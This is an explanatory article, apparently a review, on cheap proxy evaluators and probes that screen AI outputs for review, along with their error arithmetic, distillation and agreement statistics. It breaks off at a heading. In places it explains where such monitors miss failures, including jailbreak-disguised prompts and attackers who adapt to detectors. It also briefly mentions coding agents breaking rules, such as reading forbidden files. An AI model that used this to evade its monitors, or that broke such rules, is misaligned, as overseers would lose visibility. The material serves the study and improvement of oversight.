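# Cheap proxy evaluators for screening AI outputs, and what they miss

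## What a cheap screen does and how its errors are counted

A cheap proxy evaluator is a program that scores an AI system's outputs in place of a slower, more expensive judge. That judge, called the reference evaluator, may be a strong language model that checks each output against a written policy, or a group of human experts. Developers often train the proxy to reproduce the reference evaluator's verdicts, which is called distillation when the reference evaluator is a larger model. They then use the proxy's scores to decide which outputs the reference evaluator will review. A proxy and a cut-off score, called the threshold, together form a screen. Outputs that score above the threshold go to review, and the rest pass.

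A failure is an output with the defect the developer is looking for, such as an invented citation, an insult or usable instructions for a cyberattack. Screens are harder to assess than they look because failures are usually rare. A screen can flag 90% of failures and still fill the review queue almost entirely with sound outputs.

### Why developers do not review everything

Human judgement is the usual standard for evaluating open-ended text, but it is slow and expensive. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gathers approximate costs and times from earlier studies for 1,000 judgements: $1,000 or more and days for human evaluators, $10 to $50 and hours for a language model, and ten cents and a few minutes for BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close a text is in meaning to a reference answer. BERTScore also matches human labels less closely than language models do. Commey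 puts its correlation with them at 0.40 to 0.60, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for language models, with wide variation between tasks.

A few thousand dollars may not sound prohibitive, but a product in constant use produces its outputs without end. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that checking every interaction with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of running the first. Their alternative at Google DeepMind is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model already running, so that the probe's own arithmetic is the only extra expense. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. (They screen users' prompts for cyberattack requests, not the model's outputs, but the economics carry over.)

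OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes the same difficulty with models that reason through a written policy before labelling a text. These models take too much time and computing power to run easily on all of a platform's content, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what its own internal reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, assesses. Full coverage is still possible if a developer is willing to use enough computing power. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use in external deployment for misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost".

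### The path of one output

The proxy scores each output from the generator. Outputs that score at or below the threshold go to the user, and the rest go to the reference evaluator, whose verdict determines what happens to them.

*SafeChat*, a talk by Pereira, describes this kind of screening in the chat filter at the delivery company DoorDash. The messages come from people rather than an AI, but the screening works the same way. Customers and couriers send more than 4 million messages a day, and a language model takes 2 to 10 seconds to rate each one, which is far too slow for a chat. So a small classifier, which DoorDash trained on its own data to respond in under 100 milliseconds, scores every message first. Messages with an "unsafe" score of 0.5 or less go straight through. A language model rates the rest, fewer than 10% of the total, on several scales, such as threat and profanity. DoorDash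 then acts according to severity, censoring a swear word, blocking an insult, or offering to cancel the order after a threat. Pereira compares the classifier to an airport metal detector, which flags people for a closer look without establishing that they are dangerous.

Incidents of verbal abuse at DoorDash fell by roughly half after the company introduced the system. That figure covers the classifier, the language model and the sanctions together, and doesn't show how many unsafe messages the classifier missed.

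Some screens do not hold an output back while they check it. *Escalate or Close* (2026), on the triage of web attacks, distinguishes a fast first tier that traffic passes through from one that reads a copy of the traffic. When the screen reads a copy, the application has already served a request by the time anyone flags it, so the screen can only detect harm afterwards.

The design is older than language models. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, wanted to find faces in video at 15 frames a second. A face detector has to examine every position and scale in an image, but at most a few dozen of the some 50,000 windows it examines contain a face, as Viola and Jones note in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*. They arranged 38 classifiers in a cascade, from the simplest to the most elaborate,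 and discarded a window as soon as any classifier rejected it. A first stage built on two features needed about 60 processor instructions. With its threshold set low enough, it kept every face in a validation set and discarded 60% of the windows without one. Viola and Jones credit an earlier detector by Rowley and colleagues, in which a fast, less accurate network picked candidate regions for a slower one. Much later, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, proposed language models as a substitute for human raters, whom they called "exceptionally slow and costly". They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. By 2026 the language model was itself the expensive judge. Kramár and colleagues put a probe in front of it and trace their two-stage arrangement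 back to Viola and Jones.

### Catching failures and choosing among outputs

Developers also use proxy scores to choose among several answers to one prompt. A generator writes the answers, the proxy scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Zheng and colleagues describe two forms of judging that roughly fit the two uses. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one output, and in pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers or marks them as tied. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), on résumé screening, also separates scoring one item from ranking several or picking the best.

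Different errors matter for choosing the best candidate and for screening. If a proxy's scores all rise by the same amount, the ranking and the choice stay the same, but a screen with a fixed threshold flags more outputs. Zheng and colleagues raised a similar concern when they warned that absolute scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changes. A proxy that confuses the best and second-best answers is bad at choosing, but this doesn't harm a screen if both answers are sound and score below the threshold.

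### Counting the errors of a screen

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 outputs, 200 are failures, so the base rate (the share of outputs that are failures) is 0.2%. The screen flags 90% of the failures (its recall) and 5% of the sound outputs (its false positive rate). We assume for now that the reference evaluator makes no mistakes.

The screen flags 180 of the 200 failures and passes 20. It also flags 5% of the 99,800 sound outputs, which is 4,990. Reviewers therefore receive 5,170 outputs, and 94,830 go out without review. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are failures, is 180 divided by 5,170, or 3.5%, so reviewers read about 29 outputs for each failure they find. The false omission rate, the share of passed outputs that are failures, is 20 divided by 94,830, or about one in 4,700.

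Failures are 17 times as common in the review queue as in the outputs at large, even though the screen's precision is only 3.5%. Accuracy, the share of all outputs that the screen sorts correctly, is even less useful than precision, because it is 95% for this screen and 99.8% for one that flags nothing. Viola and Jones had the same problem in detecting faces, and they trained each stage of their detector for a very high detection rate and a modest false positive rate instead of low overall error.

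Now let the generator improve until it produces a tenth as many failures.

| | 200 failures | 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Failures flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 4,990 | 4,999 |
| Total flagged | 5,170 | 5,017 |
| Precision | 3.5% | 0.36% |
| Failures passed | 20 | 2 |
| Total passed | 94,830 | 94,983 |
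| False omission rate | 0.021% | 0.0021% |

Recall depends only on the failures and the false positive rate only on the sound outputs, so a change in the mixture affects neither, provided that the remaining failures are as easy to detect as the ones that disappeared. They may not be if the improvement removed the obvious ones. The number of outputs sent for review hardly changes, because nearly all of them are false alarms. Precision and the false omission rate both fall about tenfold. The false omission rate falls even though the screen has not improved, which is a reason to be wary of anyone who advertises a screen by how few of the outputs it passes are failures.

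With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, the two rates that move are:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

false omission rate = *b*(1 − *r*) / (*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

Precision from a test set therefore means little without a realistic base rate *b*. The screen in the example has a precision of 95% on a balanced set, half failures and half sound outputs, but its precision would be 15%, 49% and 67% at base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-moderation service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), reports precision at these three assumed rates. If a detector raises no false alarms in a small test set, the formula gives a precision of 100% at every base rate, so *SITO* uses the lower confidence limit for recall and the upper limit for the false positive rate.

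The base rate has to come from ordinary traffic. OpenAI built one set of safety tests for Astra around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. A developer who used such a rate as *b* would expect far higher precision than reviewers would see.

### Against a random sample of the same size

The simplest alternative to a screen is random review, which needs no proxy. The developer draws 5,170 of the 100,000 outputs at random and sends them to the reference evaluator, at the same review cost as the screen. This sample contains about 10 failures on average, compared with 180 in the screen's queue, so random review is a very poor way to stop failures.

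Checking a random sample of all outputs with the reference evaluator gives an estimate of the overall failure rate, which the screen alone cannot provide. Ten failures among 5,170 outputs suggest a base rate of about 0.2%. Chance would usually put the count between 4 and 17, so the estimate might fall anywhere from roughly 80 to 330 failures per 100,000. This estimate is crude, but it covers every kind of failure the reference evaluator can recognise, including kinds to which the proxy gives low scores. Reviewers who find 180 failures by reading only flagged outputs cannot tell from them whether the screen missed 20 others or 2,000.

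Random review stops being useful even for this as failures become rarer. At 20 failures per 100,000, a sample of 5,017 contains one failure on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. In practice, hand-labelled samples may have to be smaller still. Pereira reports that DoorDash trusts about 1,000 hand-labelled cases for testing a moderation pipeline, because people label larger sets less carefully. DoorDash found a single-digit percentage of its messages unsafe, so 1,000 random messages would include roughly 10 to 90 unsafe ones, but at a base rate of 0.2% they would include about two.

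Most of a review budget can go to flagged outputs, with the rest going to an audit sample drawn at random from the outputs that passed. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a system that sorts content by quality for a business. When an audit stream turns up misses, a separate module assigns each one a cause, such as a badly calibrated score, a misperception by the model, or an ambiguity in the policy, because each cause needs a different repair.

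### Two layers of error

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that the reference evaluator is always right. In practice, the proxy can disagree with the reference evaluator, and the reference evaluator can itself be wrong about the output. Making the proxy imitate the reference evaluator more closely reduces only the disagreements between them.

The reference evaluator also makes substantial errors. In an internal OpenAI test, Safety Reasoner matched all the correct labels under several policies at once for 52.2% of the texts. This scoring is harsh, since one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. Kramár and colleagues report misses and false alarms separately for language models that they prompted to detect cyberattack requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. The more expensive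 Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged fewer of the harmless questions (6.7%) but missed more of the attacks (16.0%). Kramár and colleagues suspect that mistakes in their own labels account for some of the poor results.

Human experts are a better standard, but Commey notes that their ratings shift with the rubric's wording and the rater's expertise. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested five language models as judges of an AI dental hygiene coach. Despite the experts' limits, it concludes that the models cannot fully replace them, because nobody can establish how good a judge is without a set of known correct answers.

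The errors of the two layers compound. *Escalate or Close* treats the share of attacks that its first tier escalates as a ceiling on detection, because the second tier can miss some of them. If the reference evaluator in the running example detects 90% of the failures it receives, it confirms 162 of the 180 and clears the other 18. Together the two layers catch 81% of failures and let 38 through, compared with 20 in the earlier count. The developer's records list those 18 as false alarms by the proxy, so a proxy retrained on the records will learn to pass them.

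## Training a cheap scorer to copy an expensive one

To build a proxy, a developer chooses a kind of model and a set of labelled outputs to train it on. Both choices limit what the proxy can catch. The labels usually come from the reference evaluator, called the teacher, and the proxy that learns from them is called the student.

### Four kinds of cheap scorer

The easiest approach is to put the policy in the prompt of a small general-purpose language model. This needs no training data, and the developer can change the policy by editing the text. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with three Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers and guessing scores 50%. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 79% over four categories. Letting it reason before answering raised the average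 to 90% using less than twice the computation, while putting seven worked examples in the prompt gave under half that gain using about eight times the computation. On safety questions, a written rubric worked better than reasoning, raising the same model's score from 84% to 95% with about a quarter more computation.

There seems to be a minimum size for a useful judge, though. The 0.6-billion-parameter model stayed below 50% on the difficult chat comparisons whatever Jayarao and colleagues added to the prompt, and the rubric made it slightly worse on safety. *SLMJury* (2026) reports better results for somewhat larger models. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, matched the correct verdicts almost 90% of the time across eight benchmarks while writing at most ten tokens, and a model with under 5 billion parameters reached 88%. But the gap between accuracy on mathematics and on general questions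 ranged from under 10% to nearly 40% across model families, so a developer should test a small judge on the kind of output it will screen.

A fine-tuned generative judge is the same sort of model, trained further on outputs labeled with verdicts. It costs as much per word as any model of its size, but training lets a smaller model do the job. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether an answer matched a known correct one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model got 50% of these decisions right with prompting alone and 94% after fine-tuning. Training can also make verdicts more consistent, though a consistent judge can still be wrong. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter judge's instability score was less than half its base model's.

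Much of a generative judge's compute goes to writing text, but a screen needs only a score. One way to avoid the writing is to have the model complete a sentence such as "The dialogue was ..." and compare the probabilities of "harmful" and "not" as the next word. Another is to use an encoder, a model that reads a whole text and returns a score but cannot write. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained an encoder with 210 million parameters that got 98.5% of the MMLU decisions right, matching a prompted model with 14 billion. It takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor. However, the fine-tuned 0.6-billion-parameter model beat it on two reading tests that neither had trained on. Every task in the study also supplied the correct answer for comparison, which makes judging much easier than deciding unaided whether advice is dangerous.

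The developer also loses the explanation for each score. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) describes a judge that returns only a yes or no, and reports that the judge occasionally struggles with ambiguous justifications and symbolic detail.

Probes take the least computation of the four to run, but they require access to the monitored model's activations, so a developer who rents the model through an interface that returns only text cannot use them. They may also need a good deal of labelled data because nobody knows in advance what an activation means, according to *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025). The same study found that adding a prompt about the monitoring task before the probe reads the activations made probes considerably more accurate, though the prompt requires extra computation on the large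 model.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, measured how much accuracy is lost when probes replace language-model monitors. They trained the probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a bad answer could do serious harm. The probes used about a millionth of the monitors' computation, and overall they distinguished high-stakes conversations from others about as well as monitors of 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%.

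### Collecting verdicts and training on them

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) used the usual distillation procedure to build How2Judge, a scorer for step-by-step instructions. It checks for critical failures, which are faults that would stop someone from reaching the goal. For example, one set of instructions for selling a share in a flat left out the 30 days that the co-owners have to respond.

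The first step is to sample outputs. Chang and colleagues took theirs from at least fourteen models, ranging from partly trained 1-billion-parameter models to commercial ones. Variety matters because a student trained on only one generator's mistakes may not detect another's.

Next, the teacher, GPT-5, compared each set of instructions with a reference version and listed the critical failures. A single critical failure was enough to label the set a "failure". Chang and colleagues collected 73,000 annotations from GPT-5 at about $15 per 7,000 examples, which would put the total at roughly $160. They paid $3,600 for three people to label 200 examples. At these prices, it makes sense to train on the teacher's verdicts and save the human ones for testing.

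When a task has an answer key, a developer can check the teacher's verdicts before training the student to copy them. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, used mathematics problems and exam questions with known answers, and sorted the teacher's explanations by whether they ended in the right verdict. Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to imitate only the explanations that did, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs to train it to prefer an explanation with the right verdict over one with the wrong verdict.

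The developer then removes any training example that also appears in the test set, as Chang and colleagues did with their 200 human-labelled examples. Otherwise the student could score well by memorizing the test examples.

For a scorer that outputs a probability, the remaining choice is between hard labels and the teacher's probabilities. Let *p* be the student's probability that an output is a failure, and let *y* be the teacher's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 for a sound output. Training on hard labels minimises the average of

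hard-label loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the teacher instead supplies a probability *q* that the output is a failure, *q* takes the place of *y*:

soft-label loss = −[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

Suppose the teacher gives an output a 30% chance of being a failure. Its hard label is 0, the same as for a plainly sound output. The student minimizes its loss on the hard label by predicting 0, and on the soft label by predicting *p* = 0.3. Soft labels therefore help with screening, where the threshold may well be below 0.5 to catch doubtful cases. A student can still learn intermediate scores from hard labels, because similar outputs will sometimes get different labels, but it needs more examples.

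Some hosted models return only text, without probabilities. When a teacher reasons at length before its verdict, the probability of its final word is often close to 0 or 1 even in doubtful cases. The developer can run the teacher several times on each output and use the share of "failure" verdicts as *q*, but that multiplies the cost of labelling. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used about a million hard labels and found that 100,000 did as well for multiple-choice and mathematics questions. Only the reading tasks, where the encoder has to use the context, kept improving noticeably with more labels.

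Calibration, done after training, adjusts the student's scores so that about 80% of outputs scored 0.8 are positive. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the student's raw score (the logarithm of the odds) by a constant. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that a constant of 1.75 worked well for their encoder. It lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.84. Temperature scaling changes what a threshold means but doesn't improve the ranking, because the outputs stay in the same order.

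The last step is a test on human labels that played no part in training.

### What agreement with the teacher implies about agreement with people

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B on GPT-5's annotations for three passes through the data. On the 200 human-labelled examples, the resulting judge agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% and with the majority of the three human annotators on 80.5%. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 83.0%. Individual annotators agreed with the others at rates from 84.7% to 88.5%, only a little higher than GPT-5's rate.

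The figure for agreement with the teacher limits the figure for agreement with people, but only loosely. Suppose that student and teacher agree at rate *a*, and teacher and humans at rate *b* (which stood for the base rate in the earlier formulas but does not here). The student then departs from the teacher on a share 1 − *a* of the outputs, and the teacher departs from the humans on a share 1 − *b*. When there are only two labels, two departures on the same output cancel out, and the student is back in agreement with the humans. If *m* is the share of outputs on which both departures happen,

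student–human disagreement = (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) − 2*m*

Student–human agreement is lowest when the departures never coincide. Then *m* is 0 and the agreement rate is *a* + *b* − 1. Agreement is highest, at 1 − |*a* − *b*|, when the smaller group of departures falls entirely inside the larger one. This range holds as long as *a* and *b* add up to at least 1.

With *a* = 0.905 and *b* = 0.830, the student's agreement with people could be anywhere from 73.5% to 92.5%. A developer who knew only those two figures could not tell whether the student was much worse than its teacher or much better. Closer copying narrows the range around *b*. At *a* = 0.99, the student would agree with people on 82% to 84% of outputs.

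Because all three percentages come from the same 200 examples, the formula also shows how the two models' errors overlapped. How2Judge and GPT-5 disagreed on 19 examples, and the annotators sided with GPT-5 on 12 of them and with How2Judge on 7. If the disagreements were unrelated to GPT-5's mistakes, about 3 of the 19 would have fallen on those mistakes, so How2Judge may have corrected GPT-5 slightly more often than chance would predict, though the counts are too small to be sure. By the annotators' standard, How2Judge was wrong on 39 examples, and GPT-5 made the same mistake on 27 of them.

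Chang and colleagues built How2Judge to compare models on a benchmark where failures are common, and it seems to do that well, with an agreement rate of 80.5%. At this setting, though, it would be a poor screen for rare failures. The percentages for each class imply that 98 of the 200 examples were failures, and that How2Judge found 78 of them and flagged 19 of the 102 sound ones. At the same rates, it would flag about 159 of the 200 failures in the running example of 100,000 outputs, along with about 18,600 sound outputs.

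### Reusing the model that is already running

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, shows how much a developer can save by not running a separate classifier. The researchers were trying to detect attempts to get information about biological weapons out of a language model. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. They tested two cheaper methods. One used a set of linear probes. The other copied the final layer or layers of the main model and retrained the copy as a classifier that shares the earlier layers with the main model.

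Both trained on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Claude models wrote all the prompts from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, and Cunningham and colleagues then disguised many of them with ciphers, other languages and known jailbreak templates (wordings that get a model to ignore its restrictions). For comparison, they trained separate classifiers of four sizes on the same data, which cost 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run as the main model. The harmful test prompts included disguises that were not in the training set, and 2,500 prompts that human attackers had used successfully against other systems. The measure was the share of harmful prompts caught, averaged over false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, with extra weight on the low ones.

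| Method | Extra computation | Detection, against separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Below the smallest (0.6%) |
| Probe on each token, with a moving average | 0.1% | Between the second (2%) and third (9%) |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between the second (2%) and third (9%) |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About level with the largest (25%) |

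Cunningham and colleagues could not publish the model's architecture, so some of their compute figures are only illustrative, including those for the retrained layer and the two probes that use the least compute. The averaging probe is weak on long prompts because averaging dilutes a short harmful passage. Retraining more layers, up to sixteen, was not clearly better than retraining one.

Developers often choose between models by their validation loss, which is the loss on examples from the same source as the training data. Choosing the classifier with the lowest validation loss here would have meant rejecting the retrained layers, one of the best options in the study. The retrained layers had a much higher loss than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test prompts, and about the same loss as much smaller classifiers that did far worse. Cunningham and colleagues think the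 large model underneath helped with unfamiliar prompts, a benefit that more synthetic examples of the same kind could not reveal.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the small separate models. Cunningham and colleagues say that more training data, or distillation from a larger model, might shift the comparison back in their favour. The study also classified only prompts, not the main model's outputs. The human attackers had worked against other models and didn't know these detectors existed, so nobody has shown how well the detectors work against an attacker who adapts to them. A probe might do worse against such an attacker because it is part of the model under attack.

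### What training fixes in advance

The student is trained to copy the teacher's mistakes too, because both losses are smallest when it reproduces the teacher exactly. More labels from the same teacher do not fix this.

The student also learns a fixed definition of failure. In pilot rounds, Chang and colleagues found that some annotators marked any difference from the reference instructions as critical, while others missed obvious faults in well-written text. Agreement was only 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.59 after they clarified the definition, improved annotator training and picked the annotators who best understood the definition. They also put this definition in the teacher's prompt. If they changed what counts as critical, they could rewrite the prompt in a minute, but the student would need new labels and retraining.

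Balanced training sets, like the one at Anthropic, give the student enough failures to learn from, but they inflate its scores, just as a balanced test set inflates precision. A well-calibrated score of 0.95 on a balanced set means odds of 19 to 1 that the output is a failure. A developer who knows the base rate can easily correct for this. At the running example's base rate of 0.2%, multiplying those odds by 0.002/0.998 gives a probability of 3.7%.

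Synthetic examples differ from real ones in ways that no formula corrects. When McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to write high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, the results contained telltale words, and a probe could have learned those words instead of the stakes. They had to generate the situations before the messages, then discard examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort. They also removed conversations whose stakes GPT-4o rated as middling or uncertain, both from the training data and from the real conversations they tested on. This gives clean labels, but the reported accuracy comes from clear cases, while a screen in use also receives doubtful ones.

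A few real examples help a great deal. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes by adding just 32 conversations from the setting where the probes would be used, and with more of these conversations the probes outperformed a prompted 70-billion-parameter model. But half of the 32 were high-stakes. If 0.2% of outputs are failures, a developer would have to review about 8,000 random outputs to find 16. Taking them from outputs that an existing screen has flagged is much quicker, but it only provides failures that the screen already detects.

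### Moving a trained judge to a new task

Developers will want to reuse a working judge on other tasks and newer generators, but early results were discouraging. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four judges fine-tuned from open models of 2023. Each came close to GPT-4 on its own kind of test, and one, Prometheus, beat it. But Prometheus was trained to grade single answers, and it chose correctly between two answers 25% of the time, compared with 82% for a judge trained on that test's format. Having Prometheus grade each answer separately and comparing the grades raised its accuracy to 54%. On multi-turn conversations, all four judges scored between 49% and 55%, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

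Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned these judges into classifiers for one task. Telling two of them to focus on one quality, such as factual accuracy, mostly changed their results little. An encoder trained on the same data as one judge reached 81% on the test, almost the same as the judge. If a fine-tuned judge behaves like a classifier, there is little reason to pay for one that generates text, although the encoder fell far behind on one of the four test sets.

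Later work on newer models found the same difficulty in milder forms. Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from older, weaker generators and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy fell every time, across three base models and three training methods. Part of the fall may be only because a strong model's wrong answers are harder to spot. To avoid this problem, they also compared judges trained on old answers with judges trained on new ones, testing both on the same new answers. The judges trained on new answers always did better, by as much as 7.6 percentage points with DPO but only slightly with supervised fine-tuning. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training, even when the generators were the same.

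Using a bigger judge does not reliably improve performance on unfamiliar data. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), fine-tuning improved both an 8-billion-parameter judge and a 70-billion-parameter judge on data similar to their training data. On an unfamiliar benchmark, the smaller judge improved but the larger one got worse. *JudgePanel* (2026) describes another 70-billion-parameter judge that does well on RewardBench but badly on JudgeBench, a different test of judges.

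The encoder of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues is the best evidence for transfer. On tests left out of its training, it was 98.6% accurate on one set of multiple-choice questions and 95% on one set of arithmetic problems. It also worked on answers from generators absent from its training. But its task was always to compare an answer with a correct one. A trained judge seems to transfer more easily to new material than to a new kind of judgement.

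Probes can also do worse on data they were not trained on. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a probe on a judge model's activations lost accuracy in all six transfers between two sets of mathematics problems. In five of the six, the judge's own probability of answering "yes", which needs no training, would have worked better. The numerical precision and the permitted answer length changed along with the problems, so the cause is unclear. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), probes beat the judge's own verdict on only one of eight benchmarks they had not been trained on. Probes transferred better in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), where they predicted whether a judge would change its verdict if the two answers swapped places. Trained on one benchmark, they still worked on another, with a 69% to 85% chance of ranking a verdict that changed above one that did not. This may be because they were predicting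 a tendency of the judge, which stays the same when the questions change.

In most of these cases the developer needs some labels from the new task, and how to use them depends on how many there are. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) compared ways of adjusting an existing judge to match human ratings. With few labels, recalibrating the judge's output probabilities was competitive with methods that learn from its internal activations, and it transferred better between benchmarks, though these experiments were preliminary. *JudgePanel* proposes using 200 to 500 human-labelled examples for each new domain. Its method uses them to generate written deliberations and fine-tune a small set of added weights, leaving the rest of the judge unchanged.

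## Measuring agreement with the expensive evaluator

A developer can test how well a proxy substitutes for the reference evaluator by having both judge the same sample of outputs, called the validation set, and comparing their verdicts. Several statistics summarise the comparison, and they can support opposite conclusions about the proxy.

### Percent agreement and corrections for chance

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which the two verdicts match. With *b* again standing for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate,

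percent agreement = *br* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)

The agreement rate is easy to understand and works well enough when failures and sound outputs are about equally common. Otherwise, it mostly reflects performance on the more common class. If 1% of outputs are failures, a screen that flags nothing agrees with the reference evaluator 99% of the time, even though its recall is zero.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. Let *A* be the observed agreement. Let *E* be the agreement to expect if the two evaluators flagged outputs independently of each other, each at its usual rate. If the proxy flags a share *s* of all outputs, then

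*E* = *bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*)

kappa = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the screen that flags nothing, *s* is 0 and *E* and *A* are both 99%, so kappa is 0.

Kappa can identify the useless screen, but it also changes with the base rate. The screen in the running example has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. On a validation set that is half failures, it agrees with the reference evaluator 92.5% of the time and *E* is 50%, so kappa is 0.85. At a base rate of 1%, agreement rises to 94.95%, but *E* rises to 93.27%, because two evaluators that pass nearly everything agree on most outputs by chance. Kappa falls to 0.25, and at the running example's base rate of 0.2% it is 0.06, although the screen hasn't changed. A difference in kappa between two validation sets may therefore be due to their base rates.

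A different weakness led Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, to replace kappa with Scott's pi. Kappa takes each evaluator's own flagging rate as given, so it partly excuses a proxy that flags far too much. Scott's pi has the same formula but calculates *E* from the average of the two flagging rates, *m*:

*E* = *m*² + (1 − *m*)²

Suppose the reference evaluator flags 20% of outputs, and the proxy flags the same ones plus another 40%. They agree on 60% of outputs. Kappa is 0.29, while pi is 0.17. (One appendix of *Judging the Judges* prints kappa's formula under pi's name, so it isn't certain which of them produced the published figures. The two are close when agreement is high.)

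Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is almost identical to Scott's pi when two evaluators have both judged every output. It also handles more than two raters, missing labels, and ordered scales, where confusing a 4 with a 5 counts less than confusing a 1 with a 5. That makes it good for checking whether human raters share a definition of failure.

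All three coefficients can be close to zero when raw agreement is high, which researchers call the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports one rating scale on which 78.6% of ratings matched exactly, none differed by more than a point, and kappa was −0.11. Some researchers have therefore dropped kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses two alternatives, PABAK, which is 2*A* − 1, and Gwet's AC1. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) also prefers AC1 for judging search results, where relevant documents are scarce. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but with *E* = 2*m*(1 − *m*), which is small when nearly all the labels are the same.

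| | Flags nothing, 1% failures | Example screen, 50% failures | Example screen, 1% failures | Example screen, 0.2% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 99% | 92.5% | 95% | 95% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Scott's pi | −0.005 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Recall | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

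AC1 is stable, but at a base rate of 1% it gives a higher score to the screen that flags nothing than to the one that catches 90% of failures, which is a worse fault for screening than kappa's.

The kappa "paradox", in which kappa is near zero despite high raw agreement, may also deserve more attention. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared language-model judges with human annotators on rule violations by coding agents. For one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, kappa was 0.85 on forbidden file reading but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation. The paper attributes the low values to rarity, since a few disagreements can then lower kappa sharply. But with two labels, observed agreement minus chance agreement, *A* − *E*, equals 2*b*(1 − *b*)(*r* − *f*), where *b* is the violation rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate. Kappa is therefore negative only when recall is lower than the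 false positive rate, which means the judge flagged a smaller share of the rare violations than of the clean runs in that sample. With so few violations, this may be due to chance, but the high raw agreement is not evidence that the judge can detect them.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing a judge by Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate, instead of any agreement coefficient. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of sound outputs passed, ranks judges identically. J is 0.85 for the example screen at every base rate, and 0 for the screen that flags nothing. Its drawback is that it gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of false positive rate. A screen with 95% recall and a 10% false positive rate also has a J of 0.85, but in the running example it would send 10,170 outputs to review, compared with 5,170 for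 the original.

### Measures that need no threshold

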